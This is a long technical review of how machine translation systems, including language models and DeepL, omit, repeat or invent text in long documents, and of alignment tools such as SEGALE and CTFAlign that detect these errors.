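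These shares may hide failures on the longest texts. The paper describes the figure only as a ratio of translated data, which could mean documents or words. The English test set had 87 news, speech, social media and fiction documents, and only two were chapters of nearly 5,000 words. If the share counts documents, a model could have failed on both chapters in every language and still reached 97%. If it counts words, GPT-4.1 must have translated almost all the chapters in one go, because they make up 27% of the text.

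#### What the raters could see

For most language pairs, the raters recorded how serious each error was but not what kind it was, so a missing clause and a badly mistranslated one can both appear as a major error. Across all systems, they found an average of 0.2 major errors per segment (about 100 words) in translations from English into Japanese and 1.7 into Icelandic. An unknown fraction of these were omissions.

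For English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese, the raters used MQM, which records omissions and additions separately. But to avoid tiring them, the organisers cut each document to at most 12 source sentences. English news documents averaged 26 sentences and social media threads 64, so the Korean raters saw less than half of a typical article and less than a fifth of a typical thread. The organisers split the fiction chapters into passages of up to 12 sentences instead.

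This is unfortunate because we would most expect problems at the end of a long text. In the TED talk experiment, TowerBase's quality fell most in the last part of long chunks. If a language model translated the first 12 sentences of a news article well and then began to skip text, an MQM rater would give it full marks.

The 2025 evaluation also included three public translation services, but the organisers anonymised them, so its results can't be used to judge DeepL or Google Translate.

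#### The 2026 competition

For 2026, WMT announced a different kind of human evaluation, in which raters compare translations from several systems. It evidently took place, since Kocmi and colleagues, in their paper on Cohere's translation model, cite a report on the results subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". Comparing translations could make omissions easier to notice, because a sentence missing from one may be present in another. The organisers also planned to have people rate nearly every entry instead of first removing the weaker ones automatically. They reserved the right to leave out obviously broken systems, which makes sense for a ranking but could exclude the systems that lose whole pages.

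The organisers announced news, social media and spoken dialogue as domains, with another still to be chosen. Fiction, the source of the longest texts in 2025, was not on the list. The organisers also said they would collect translations from fewer commercial models and more open ones, except in a few language pairs.

### How far the results apply to newer models and longer texts

The following table collects the main results for language models, including some from earlier sections. The rows can't be ranked against one another because almost every study counted something different.

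| Study | Models | Languages | Length per request | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | TowerBase 7B | English to French | 2,048 tokens | Source sentences with no translation | About 3% |
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | Chinese to English | About 6 sentences | Documents with an omission | 14 of 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Seven open models | Chinese to English | 1,000 to 8,000 tokens | Quality and unmatched sentences | Sharp decline at 4,000 or 8,000 for most |
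| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Four commercial models | English to 11 languages | Mostly short texts | Confirmed hallucinations, without omissions | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Kocmi and colleagues, 2025 | 14 language models | Many pairs | Up to about 5,000 words | Data translated as whole documents | 27% to 97% |
| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Nine models, including GPT-5.2 | Fiction | About 2,048 words | Errors marked by a language model | Better than with single segments |

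The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and even the commercial models in the hallucination study have had several successors. Some samples are also small. With 14 omissions in 100 documents, the true rate for that model could plausibly be from 8% to 22%.

Language models still translate worse when texts get long enough, but the length at which quality starts to fall has clearly increased. NLLB lost text with chunks of only 256 tokens. TowerBase held up to about 768, and most of the open models in the book experiment got worse at 4,000 or 8,000. GPT-5.2 still benefited from longer input at 2,048 words. These studies used different languages and measures, so the lengths aren't directly comparable. It is reasonable to expect models released since then to handle even longer texts.

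Better models probably still have a length beyond which they omit text. In 2026, Tan and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of the time and still reported significant omissions above about 4,000 tokens. As models improve, the remaining omissions may also become harder to find, because a single sentence missing every few pages is less noticeable than a chapter reduced to a summary.

A 200-page contract has about 65,000 tokens in English, which is much longer than anything in the table and eight times as long as the longest chunks of the novel. The evidence also comes mainly from fiction, talks, news and web text. Contracts have more numbered clauses and repeated wording, which could make a model more likely to lose its place or could help it keep track. We can't tell from these tests which effect is stronger.

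Users can measure the failure rate on their own documents, but they need a fairly large trial to learn much. Suppose someone translates 30 chunks, compares each one with the source and finds nothing missing. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result rules out only failure rates above about 10%. A contract split into 50 similar chunks could still have five with missing text.

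## What is known about DeepL on multi-paragraph text

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often DeepL omits, repeats or invents text in long documents. WMT anonymised the online services it tested in 2025, and other recent comparisons have scored single sentences or asked which translation people preferred. DeepL's documentation is more useful because it describes several ways in which text can disappear before or after the model translates it, and users can test for these.

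### Engines and limits

DeepL has run both "classic" models and "next-gen" ones, which it describes as language models specialised for translation. Since November 2024, users of DeepL's API have been able to request either the fastest or the highest-quality translation. According to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, the company upgraded the model behind the high-quality option in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, with another upgrade planned for June. The classic model behind the fast option was more than two years old, and in 2026 DeepL began replacing it with a faster variant of the newer model.

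Users can't choose a particular version of DeepL's model. In its May 2026 API reference, *Translate Text*, the company reserves the right to "quietly change" which model handles a request. A completeness test from last year may therefore be weak evidence about the model in use today.

DeepL's length limits depend on how the user submits the text. One API request can hold up to 50 texts and 128 KiB in total, or about 130,000 characters of English. A 200-page contract has roughly 300,000 characters, so it would need at least three requests. Uploading the contract as a file avoids splitting it. DeepL's *Usage and limits* lists a maximum of 500,000 characters per file on free API plans. On paid plans, DeepL raised the limit for Word, PowerPoint and PDF files from 1 million to 5 million characters in October 2026. The contract would be too long for a free account in the app, for which DeepL's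 *Translating whole documents with the app* lists a limit of 100,000 characters per Word file.

These are limits on what DeepL accepts. They don't reveal how much text the model translates at once, which matters more for omissions.

### Sentence splitting and context

DeepL's documentation names one setting that can cause an omission. By default, DeepL splits a text into sentences at punctuation marks and line breaks before translating it. Developers can turn this off, but DeepL's *Translating Large Volumes of Text* warns that "overlong inputs are cut off rather than translated". DeepL doesn't define "overlong" there.

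It is unclear how this affects the newer models. In May 2026, DeepL stated that these models ignore the splitting setting and treat plain text as a single unit. If the warning about overlong inputs also applies to them, they could cut off any text that is long enough. The warning may apply only to the classic model, but neither the guide from July nor the DeepL reference from late November makes this clear. Until DeepL clarifies this, it is safer for developers to send one paragraph per text and check that the last sentence of each has been translated.

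Default splitting may divide sentences in the middle when text is copied from a PDF, because such text often has a line break at the end of every printed line. If a line of the water notice ended after *Trinken Sie das Leitungswasser bis auf Weiteres*, the model might have to translate *nicht* separately. DeepL recommends removing such breaks or using a setting that splits only at punctuation.

DeepL doesn't share context between texts in the same request, even if they are consecutive paragraphs. A developer who sends a letter as three texts should therefore use the context setting, which supplies extra text that the model uses but doesn't translate. DeepL recommends a few complete sentences in the source language. The setting applies to every text in the request and costs nothing extra.

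Some developers also add their own markers, such as paragraph numbers between unusual symbols, so they can count paragraphs afterwards. DeepL warns that the system may translate or remove these markers and recommends XML tags instead. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a paragraph is missing.

### How DeepL takes a file apart and rebuilds it

More than 60% of the documents that people upload to DeepL are PDFs. According to its engineers, DeepL extracts the text with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into characters. It then puts the text into a Word file, translates it, adjusts the layout and converts the result back into a PDF. Translations are often longer than their sources, so the software changes the font size of each passage in half-point steps until it fits.

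If OCR misses a line, that text is lost before the model receives it, and the model may still produce a fluent paragraph from the rest. The engineers note that the model can often work out the intended meaning when OCR makes small errors, such as misspelling a word. This does not help when OCR leaves out information such as a deadline.

DeepL measures how well a layout survives by dividing each page into areas such as headings, body text and images, and calculating how much the original and translated areas overlap. It also counts pages, images and tables, and raises a separate quality flag if any of these counts changes. The landlord's letter wouldn't raise this flag after losing its middle paragraph, because it would still have one page, no images and no tables. Its overlap score might fall, but the score can also fall when a complete translation is shorter than its source. DeepL doesn't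 say whether users see the flag.

DeepL says that it translates every element of a file, including captions and footnotes, but its more detailed guidance lists exceptions. DeepL says it can't translate text inside images in Word, PowerPoint or Excel files, and suggests converting the file to PDF first. This may be out of date for PowerPoint, because in September 2026 DeepL added an API option to leave embedded images untranslated. In InDesign files, a longer translation can overflow its frame, and the excess text stays in the file but is hidden until someone enlarges the frame.

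File handling can also add text. DeepL's *Document translations* warns that in OpenDocument files, DeepL may translate passages deleted with change tracking but never formally removed. A clause struck from a lease could then reappear in the English version, and a checker might mistake it for a hallucination. DeepL may also translate hidden comments in XML files.

### Finding where the text disappeared

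If the translation of the landlord's letter lacks the paragraph on the deposit, the user can narrow down the cause by pasting parts of the letter into the text translator as plain text.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| File extraction or rebuilding | Paste the whole letter as text | The paragraph is now there |
| Splitting | Paste the letter again without line breaks inside sentences, and with full stops in place of semicolons | The paragraph was missing from the pasted letter but is now there |
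| Translation model | Paste the missing paragraph alone, then each of its sentences | Text is still missing, even from a single sentence |

The tests can't always distinguish errors caused by splitting the text from errors caused by the model, because a change in punctuation can also affect what the model writes. If the paragraph is missing when the whole letter is translated but complete when translated alone, the cause may be the length or the surrounding text. Moving the paragraph to the beginning can help tell which. If the end of the letter then goes missing instead, the system is probably cutting off long input.

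Trying to select the paragraph in the original PDF also helps to check a suspected extraction error. If the text can't be selected, it is probably part of an image and depends on OCR. A paragraph left in German in the translated file also suggests an extraction problem, since a model that skips a paragraph usually leaves no trace of it.

Anyone with many similar files can check which parts DeepL translates by making a test document with a different numbered sentence in the body, a footnote, a text box, a header and an image. On API plans, DeepL bills even a one-page Word file or PDF as 50,000 characters, so putting all the sentences in one file costs less than using several.

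### Reports from translators

Professional translators have described errors of this kind in public forums. In the thread *DeepL acting strangely*, started by McNally (2024), the translator Inge Schumacher reported using DeepL within the translation program Trados Studio for a French technical manual of 115,000 words. She reported that DeepL sometimes left out parts of segments next to a colon or semicolon, and sometimes repeated parts of segments. Faulty splitting is a plausible cause, since DeepL says it normally splits text at semicolons, but the fault could also lie in the model or in the connection with Trados.

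McNally had a different problem, in which a paragraph vanished from a translation on DeepL's website after someone edited the paragraph before it. Two other users reproduced this, and by the following morning it seemed to have stopped. The model had translated the text correctly before the website lost it, so comparing the source with the first output would not have revealed the error. A final check is more reliable if users run it on the file they intend to send.

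These anecdotes show that such errors have happened but not how often, because people rarely start a thread about a complete translation and both reports predate the current models.

### The comparison with Supertext

The most relevant study of DeepL on whole texts is *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* by Flückiger, Amrhein and colleagues (2025), who all worked for DeepL's competitor Supertext. They took 20 English texts from the *New York Times* and 20 German texts from the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, half of them help pages and half business news. In January 2025, they pasted each text in one piece into the free versions of DeepL and Supertext, translating the English texts into German and the German texts into English, French and Italian.

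Eight professional translators, who also worked for Supertext, compared the translations without knowing which system had produced each one. They could see the full document but judged one segment at a time, choosing the better translation or calling them equal. The researchers then counted a document as a win for the system that had won more of its segments.

| Direction | Segments | Segment ratings | Document results |
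|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 281 | Mostly equal | Supertext ahead |
| German to French | 276 | Mostly equal | Supertext ahead |
| German to Italian | 265 | Mostly equal | Supertext 10, DeepL 7, equal 3 |
| English to German | 211 | DeepL 88, Supertext 57, equal 66 | DeepL 13, Supertext 5, equal 2 |

Flückiger and colleagues suggest that Supertext did better on documents because it was more consistent. In one help page, DeepL translated *Startseite* as both "start page" and "home page", while Supertext mostly used "homepage". But no one rated a document as a whole, so the document results are only the segment ratings added up differently. They could also be due to chance. If a coin toss had decided each of the 17 Italian documents that had a winner, one system or the other would have led by at least 10 to 7 about 63% of the time. Even DeepL's clearer lead in German would occur by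 chance about 10% of the time.

The study did not count omissions. The researchers mention them once, as a preliminary impression that Supertext's German translations contained more wrong words or omissions within sentences. They matched the sentences by hand, so they would probably have noticed if DeepL had skipped one, but they report no count of skipped sentences. The ratings don't separate omissions from other faults, because a system could lose a segment over either a missing warning or an awkward phrase.

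The texts were also short, averaging 11 to 14 segments, and the researchers had cut the ends off some of them. However, Supertext published the sources, translations and ratings, so anyone could count the omissions in DeepL's 80 translations. This would take little work and give a first figure, though only for short texts and a model that DeepL has since upgraded several times.

Newer comparisons also don't show whether DeepL loses paragraphs in a long file. Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II*, used DeepL as a baseline for translating more than 1,000 English sentences from a guide to living with paralysis into German, Russian and Japanese. The best language models that could run on a translator's own computer scored close to, but below, the top commercial translation systems. These scores came from automatic metrics applied to individual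 sentences.

### DeepL's claims and its evaluation tool

DeepL says that its newer model has "a reduced risk of hallucinations" compared with general-purpose models, but gives no figure. It reports blind tests in which language experts preferred its translations 1.3 times more often than Google's and 1.7 times more often than ChatGPT-4's. These preferences don't measure how many sentences the translations left out, and ChatGPT-4 is far behind current models.

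DeepL also offers a tool that looks for errors in its translations. In *One model to translate, one model to evaluate*, DeepL acknowledges that non-experts would probably miss incomplete translations. It uses a separate model for the evaluation because, it says, language models tend to favour their own output. The tool compares source and target segment by segment and marks errors as minor, major or critical, but doesn't correct them. The error types include omission and addition, defined much as in MQM. DeepL has published no figures on how many omissions the tool finds or how often it flags a correct translation.

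The segment-by-segment method may also miss some of the losses described above. If the tool works from the text that DeepL extracted, a paragraph that OCR missed won't appear in the report. Very long segments are also a problem. DeepL flags a segment as too large if source and target together exceed 10,000 characters or if it doesn't fit into the evaluation model's context window. Someone should check these segments by hand.

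Access is still limited. The API version is in beta for selected customers, and PDF is not among the website version's listed formats, although most uploads are PDFs. Both versions cover only some language pairs, such as English and German but not English and Chinese. Business customers can evaluate 1 million characters in total until the end of 2026, enough for about three 200-page contracts.

DeepL's separate testing tool also gives each document a score up to 100. According to DeepL's *About document level score calculation*, one error lowers the score less in a longer text, and 95 or more counts as "excellent". As with the MQM score, a long contract might therefore be rated "excellent" despite a critical omission.

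## Finding missing and added sentences by aligning the translation with its source

Software can narrow down where a translation has lost or gained text, so a reviewer doesn't have to compare every page with the source. The quickest checks count paragraphs or words. More exact checks match each target sentence to the source sentence it translates, then list the sentences in either text that have no match. They find missing paragraphs more reliably than missing sentences, and often overlook a missing phrase.

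### Counting paragraphs and words

The landlord's letter has three paragraphs and its translation has two, so counting paragraphs is enough to show that one has either disappeared or merged with another. But the count would stay the same if a system dropped one paragraph and split another in two.

Merged and split sentences make sentence counts less reliable. Researchers aligned four pairs of lecture transcripts by hand for *Bilingual Corpus Mining and Multistage Fine-Tuning for Improving Machine Translation* (2023). In 84% of the alignments, one sentence matched exactly one other, and the rest involved a merger or a split. *DOLFIN* (2025), a collection of financial documents for testing translation systems, deliberately allows translations with more or fewer sentences than their sources.

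Equal counts can also hide several errors at once. A program that compared only the totals would find nothing suspicious in the faulty translation of the water notice. It has eight sentences, as many as its source, and 85 words, compared with 80 in the accurate translation. It omits "Do not", "for infants" and the sentence about 1962, which together account for 12 words. The preface, the repeated sentence and the invented request for proof of identity add 17.

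Comparing the length of a whole document with that of its translation reveals only large losses. If a 60-word paragraph is missing from a contract of 50,000 words, the total changes by about 0.1%, which is far less than normal variation. In the TED talks used by Peng and colleagues, the ratio of French to English length differed by up to about 8% between test sets.

Comparing lengths paragraph by paragraph is more sensitive, because a long paragraph nearly always has a long translation. Melamed, in *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations*, cites early research that found a correlation of 0.991 between the two lengths. A program can calculate the length ratio for each paragraph and flag paragraphs whose ratio is far from the document's average. However, if the translation leaves out paragraph 6, the program compares paragraph 6 with the translation of paragraph 7, and every later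 comparison is also mismatched. The program therefore first has to work out which parts of the two texts correspond.

### Gaps in a map of the two texts

Melamed's 1996 paper describes the first published program for finding omissions automatically. The program starts with a map of matching positions in the two texts. If character 10,000 of the source corresponds to character 11,000 of the translation, the map has a point at (10,000, 11,000). In a complete translation, the points form a fairly straight rising line. Where the translation skips a passage, the line runs almost flat, because the position in the source advances and the position in the translation doesn't.

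Melamed tried this on Canadian parliamentary debates that other researchers had aligned by hand. In one text, the program flagged ten places. Four were omissions in the published translation, four were mistakes in the hand alignment, and one was both. At the tenth, the original accidentally repeated a passage, which the translator had translated only once. A more sensitive setting also flagged "Why is the government doing this?", which had been translated simply as *Pourquoi?* Deliberate condensations like this are rarely longer than a few words, so Melamed listed the longest gaps first.

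The results were worse when the program used an automatic map, which contained errors. Melamed deleted 100 passages at a time from a translation and simulated a translator who worked down the list and stopped after three to five false alarms in a row. This translator would have found more than 90% of the missing passages when they were the length of a paragraph (553 characters), but only a little over half when they were the length of a sentence (139 characters).

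### How sentence alignment works

Modern tools compare meaning as well as position. They first split both texts into sentences. An embedding model then turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they are in different languages. The more similar two vectors are, the lower the penalty for matching their sentences. The aligner also compares groups of neighbouring sentences, so it can recognise where the translation has merged or split sentences.

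The aligner then searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty from the start of both texts to the end. At each step, it can match a group of source sentences with a group of target sentences, or skip a sentence on either side for a fixed penalty. The matches must keep the order of both texts. A skipped sentence, called a null alignment, suggests an omission if it is in the source and an addition if it is in the target.

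Trying every possible path would take far too long, so aligners use dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions for shorter texts. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the lowest cost of aligning the first *i* source sentences with the first *j* target sentences, *s* the skip cost, and *c* the cost of matching the last *a* source sentences with the last *b* target sentences. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,\,j)+s\\ D(i,\,j-1)+s\\ \min_{a,b\ge 1}\,\big[D(i-a,\,j-b)+c\big]\end{cases}$$

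The software fills in a table of these values from the beginning of the texts and records which option gave the lowest value at each point. It then traces these choices back from the end to get the alignment.

The skip cost largely determines whether an omission shows up. The landlord's letter has four source sentences and the faulty translation has two. Suppose that each correct match costs 0.10. Matching source sentences 1 and 2 together with the first English sentence costs 0.45, matching 3 and 4 with the second costs 0.40, and all other matches cost much more. (The numbers are invented.)

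| Skip cost | Two matches, two skips | Two merged groups, no skips | Everything skipped | Cheapest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 3.00 | The omission disappears into the groups |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.20 | Correct |
| 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.24 | Even good translations count as missing |

Aligners are very accurate on straightforward texts with complete translations. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* cites an error rate of about 2% on parliamentary debates for an early method that used only sentence lengths. *AlignAR* (2025) tested newer tools on Arabic-English legal and literary texts. On five easy documents, the widely used aligner Vecalign had F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.99. F1 combines the share of proposed alignments that are right with the share of true alignments found. These results don't show how well a tool detects missing sentences,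 which depends much more on the skip cost.

### How SEGALE chooses the skip cost

Wang and colleagues built SEGALE, the tool from the Chinese novel experiment, on Vecalign. The best skip cost varies with how much text is missing, so SEGALE searches for a suitable one for each document. It starts at the 20th percentile of the costs for matching single sentences and lowers the percentile by half a point at a time, realigning the document at each step.

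When the penalty for skipping a sentence gets too low, the aligner discards good matches. The number of null alignments jumps, and the average alignment cost drops because only the easiest matches remain. SEGALE stops when the average cost falls below 0.3 or null alignments exceed 15%, and returns the alignment from the previous step.

These limits may not suit a translation that has lost much of its text. If a system skipped a third of the sentences, as NLLB nearly did in the TED talk experiment, even a correct alignment would exceed 15%. Wang and colleagues tuned the limits on Chinese-to-English fiction and suggest adjusting them for other material using reference translations, in which nothing should be missing. The instructions for the released code, NVlabs' *SEGALE*, include a script for this.

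They also trained the embedding model for this task. They joined pairs of neighbouring sentences and taught the model to distinguish a full translation of each pair from one in which a sentence was missing or replaced by another from nearby.

### Scoring a document with null alignments

After aligning a document, SEGALE scores each match with an existing metric such as COMET. Each null alignment gets the worst possible score, which is 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX, another trained metric. The document's score is the average of these scores.

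Suppose a source has 20 sentences. The translation omits two and invents one, and the other 18 match one to one with an average COMET score of 0.86. There are three null alignments, so the document's score is

$$\frac{18\times 0.86+3\times 0}{18+3}\approx 0.74$$

A complete but clumsy translation could also average 0.74. SEGALE therefore also reports the null-alignment ratio, which would be zero for that translation.

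Wang and colleagues define this ratio as null alignments "over aligned sentence pairs", which could mean 3/18, or 16.7%, in this example. But their results fit a denominator that also includes the null alignments, which would make the ratio 3/21, or 14.3%. When they removed 10% of the sentences from a set of complete translations, they gave the true ratio as 10.0%. Dividing 10 nulls by the 90 remaining pairs would have given 11.1%. The difference is small when little is missing, but ratios from two tools are comparable only if both divide by the same total.

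Because the ratio combines omissions and additions, a checker has to look at the alignment itself to see which occurred.

### Testing SEGALE on translations with sentences removed

To test the method, Wang and colleagues used English-German, English-Spanish and Japanese-Chinese translations from WMT's 2024 competition, in which professionals had marked the errors. To simulate omissions, they removed 10% of the sentences from the translations. To simulate additions, they instead removed 10% of the sentences from the sources and references. In another version, GPT-4o merged 10% of neighbouring source sentences without changing their content.

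They compared SEGALE with mwerSegmenter, a tool from 2005 that cuts a translation into pieces so that the words match those of a reference translation as closely as possible. As an upper bound, they also scored the translations with the true alignments. The correlations below measure how similarly COMET and the human annotators rank the documents, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

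| Version | Correlation: true alignments | Correlation: SEGALE | Correlation: mwerSegmenter | True null ratio | SEGALE's ratio | mwerSegmenter's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| With additions | 0.385 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 10% | 11.2% | 0% |
| With omissions | 0.352 | 0.349 | 0.218 | 10% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Merged source sentences | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

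SEGALE's correlations were close to those for the true alignments, except on additions. The older tool did much worse on omissions. The tested version couldn't leave a source sentence without a translation, so it filled each gap with pieces of neighbouring sentences, which distorted their scores too. It attached each added sentence to a neighbouring one.

But SEGALE's ratio for omissions was 5.8% when the true ratio was 10%, so at least four in ten of the missing sentences produced no null alignment. The aligner probably grouped them with their neighbours, as in the letter example with a skip cost of 0.50. The embedding model's special training helped a little, raising the ratio from 4.2% to 5.8%, but LASER, an older embedding model, came closer, at 6.3%. SEGALE could still rank the documents almost as well as with the true alignments, because ranking doesn't require finding every omission.

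For someone checking a single contract, individual omissions matter more than the ranking. SEGALE reported a null-alignment rate of 0.7% when no sentence was missing. In a contract of 2,500 sentences, that would mean fewer than 20 false alarms, which a bilingual checker could review in about an hour. Missed omissions are a bigger problem than false alarms. A ratio close to zero is good evidence that no chapter is missing, but a few sentences could still be missing.

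Researchers have since adopted SEGALE for long speech translations. In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026), SEGALE divided Chinese translations of English talks correctly in 90.9% of cases, compared with 79.1% for a newer tool that matches individual words. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses SEGALE instead of mwerSegmenter, which often cut sentences in half.

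Some other tools can't detect additions at all. *Align-then-Slide* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2025) assigns every target sentence to a source sentence, even if the target sentence is invented. It doesn't penalize skipping a source sentence, and it can't assign one target sentence to two source sentences. If a translator merges sentences 2 and 3, the tool therefore reports sentence 3 as missing. Guo and colleagues reduce the effect on the overall score by also scoring groups of two to four sentences, but a checker who uses the alignment to find omissions would still have to dismiss a false alarm for each merger.

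### Aligning words across a whole document

Sentence aligners depend on software that splits the text correctly, and they can't show that half a sentence is missing. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, published in August, compare tokens instead. Their method starts with a similarity matrix, a table with a row for each source token and a column for each target token. The cell *S*ᵢⱼ contains the similarity between source token *i* and target token *j*. The score for a possible omission is

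$$d_i = 1-\max_j S_{ij}$$

If nothing in the translation resembles a source token, its score is close to 1. The same calculation on the columns finds possible additions.

In a long document, this simple version runs into trouble because most words occur more than once. If the paragraph on the deposit is missing on page 2, *Kaution* may still find a perfect match in a clause about the deposit on page 40, and its score will be low. The researchers' program, CTFAlign, therefore restricts where each token can look for a match:

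1. It divides the matrix into a two-by-two grid and averages the similarities within each block.
2. It links blocks that are each other's best match.
3. It blanks out all blocks far from any link. If some rows and columns have nothing left, it reopens the blocks where they cross, in case a passage has moved.
4. It halves the size of the blocks and repeats the process until each block is a single token.

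In the tests, the program kept eight blocks on each side of every link. That covers the whole grid in the first few rounds. Just before the last round, the blocks are two tokens wide, so the search extends only about 16 tokens beyond a link and doesn't include the deposit clause on page 40.

Wastl and colleagues tested this on translations from the 2024 WMT competition in which professionals had marked omissions and additions. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen token with an error scores higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

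| Language pair and error | Unrestricted search | CTFAlign |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, omissions | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| English to German, additions | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Japanese to Chinese, omissions | 0.733 | 0.788 |
| Japanese to Chinese, additions | 0.763 | 0.771 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because omissions are rare. In this data, they made up 0.2% of the characters for one language pair and 1.1% for the other. Suppose a setting catches 80% of omitted words and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, which is about the best a score of 0.87 usually allows. In a 50,000-word contract with 100 words omitted, it would catch 80 and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. A checker would do better to look for long runs of high-scoring words than to follow up each flagged word.

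Wastl and colleagues also used a collection of Swiss government documents in which whole paragraphs may be missing or extra. CTFAlign's scores correlated weakly with human judgements of how far the content differed (0.19 to 0.35), though this was an improvement on unrestricted search.

The method also hasn't been tested on anything as long as a 200-page contract. Such a contract has about 65,000 tokens, so its matrix would have more than four billion cells. The embedding model used in the omission tests accepts up to 40,960 tokens, so the contract would have to be split into parts.

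### Asking a language model to align the texts

Wastl and colleagues also gave the small model GPT-5.4-mini both texts with every word numbered, and asked it to list the matching pairs. They scored its answers with an error rate, where 0 means perfect agreement with human annotators and 1 means no agreement. The rate was between 0.18 and 0.63 on single sentences, depending on the language pair, but between 0.94 and 1.00 on whole documents, where almost every link was wrong. They tested only this small model, with one example in the prompt, and matching thousands of numbered words is much harder than listing missing paragraphs. Still, the result is a good reason to check a long alignment from a single request before relying on it.

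Language models do far better when they match passages instead of words. In *When Do Agents Help?*, Metzger (2026) tested passage matching on 452 classical texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan. Editors had already paired 9,833 short source passages with their English translations. Metzger joined the English into continuous text and asked each system to find the part belonging to each source passage. A result counted only if it matched the editors' version word for word.

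Four combinations of Vecalign and an embedding model recovered between 58% and 77% of the passages. Some of the misses were unavoidable because these tools match whole sentences, and the editors had often divided the text within a sentence. In one collection of Pāli verse, matching whole sentences could have recovered at most 11% of the passages.

Metzger compared these with three ways of using Muse Spark 1.3, a language model from Meta. The simplest was a single request. In another, the model worked as an agent that could run code, check its output and correct it over many steps. In the most elaborate, a model from another developer, DeepSeek, also checked the agent's alignment and prompted the agent to revise it.

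| Method | 452 short texts | Ten long texts, whole | The same ten texts in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 93.4% | 71.5% | 93.4% |
| Agent | 93.9% | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Agent and audit | 93.9% | 92.1% | 93.6% |

The long texts had up to about 6,600 English words and included the translator's notes. The differences came almost entirely from the three longest. In one of them, the auditor noticed that the agent had shifted the English for 63 consecutive passages by one position. When Metzger cut the texts into chunks of about 850 words, all three methods did equally well. But Metzger had used the editors' alignment to find the right English for each chunk. Someone checking a new translation has no such alignment, and a missing page would make the chunks harder to match up.

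A language model can also introduce the errors it is supposed to find. When it had to copy out the English in a single request, the model changed the text in a few cases and once left out a 12-word phrase from a list. In 445 of 452 sessions, the agents avoided this by using code to cut the passages out of the original. When a language model does the alignment, it is safer to have it return sentence numbers or copy the text with code.

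For all the short texts, about 400,000 English words in total, model use cost $1.16 for single requests, $2.03 for the agent and $6.02 with the audit. At these rates, aligning the 200-page contract in pieces would cost less than a dollar. The models had instructions to report missing passages instead of forcing a match, but the study measured only how many existing translations the systems could locate, not how reliably they reported missing ones.

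### Where alignment goes wrong

If a translator moves a paragraph from page 3 to page 5, an aligner that can't go backwards will probably report an omission on page 3 and an addition on page 5. Before recording either, a checker should see whether the added text translates the omitted text. The language models in Metzger's study handled a small case of reordering well. The translator of a Pāli verse had swapped its last two lines, and all three methods matched the lines by meaning, although the editors had paired them by position.

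A free translation can look like an omission because its wording has little in common with the source. Language models also seem to handle this better. According to Metzger, the best language model in *AlignAR* scored about nine points higher than Vecalign on texts whose translations were structured very differently, but another did no better than Vecalign.

Errors in splitting sentences carry over into the alignment. In Metzger's study, the software attached the section number "1." to the heading before it, which made the correct match impossible. Contracts are full of such numbers and of abbreviations with full stops, such as *Abs.* for a subsection. The choice of software matters less on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues compared two common programs on 120 sentences and found that the programs disagreed on only seven. Switching between them made no consistent difference to SEGALE's results.

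The most serious errors that sentence alignment can miss are omissions inside a sentence. In the water notice, the sentence that lost *Für Säuglinge* still matches its source well, so an aligner treats it as complete. Further checks on each matched pair can help. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, compares the lengths of the two sentences in characters and flags pairs with a similarity below 0.7. But the German sentence about bottled water is 1.32 times as long as its incomplete translation, and the one about showering is 1.29 times as long as its complete translation, so a limit strict enough to catch the error would also flag many correct sentences.

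The missing *nicht* is even harder to detect. "Drink the tap water until further notice" has nearly the same words as the correct translation, and the ratio of its length to the German is also 1.32. Word alignment might give *nicht* a high score, but it would flag many other words too. Someone who knows both languages should compare the sentences directly for warnings, deadlines and amounts of money, even if the alignment is perfect.

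## Detecting repetition and invented content inside a passage

Once alignment has paired each source passage with its translation, a program can check each pair for repeated or invented text. Finding repetition is mostly a matter of counting. Invented content is harder to find, because the program has to compare meanings across two languages or have access to the model that produced the translation. Detectors are good at finding sentences unrelated to the source, but they often miss one or two invented words. Because hallucinations are rare, most alarms on ordinary translations are likely to be false.

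### Counting repeated phrases

Guerreiro and colleagues tested a simple counter that Raunak and colleagues had used before them. It finds the most frequent four-word sequence in the source and in the translation, and flags the translation if its count is at least two higher. Suppose the manual for a coffee machine contains this made-up passage:

> Wassertank leeren: Ziehen Sie zuerst den Netzstecker. Filter reinigen: Ziehen Sie zuerst den Netzstecker. Mahlwerk reinigen: Ziehen Sie zuerst den Netzstecker.

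The source has *Ziehen Sie zuerst den* three times and a correct translation has "Pull out the plug" three times, so the difference between the two counts is zero. If the system writes "Pull out the plug first" three more times at the end, the translation's count rises to six and the program flags the passage.

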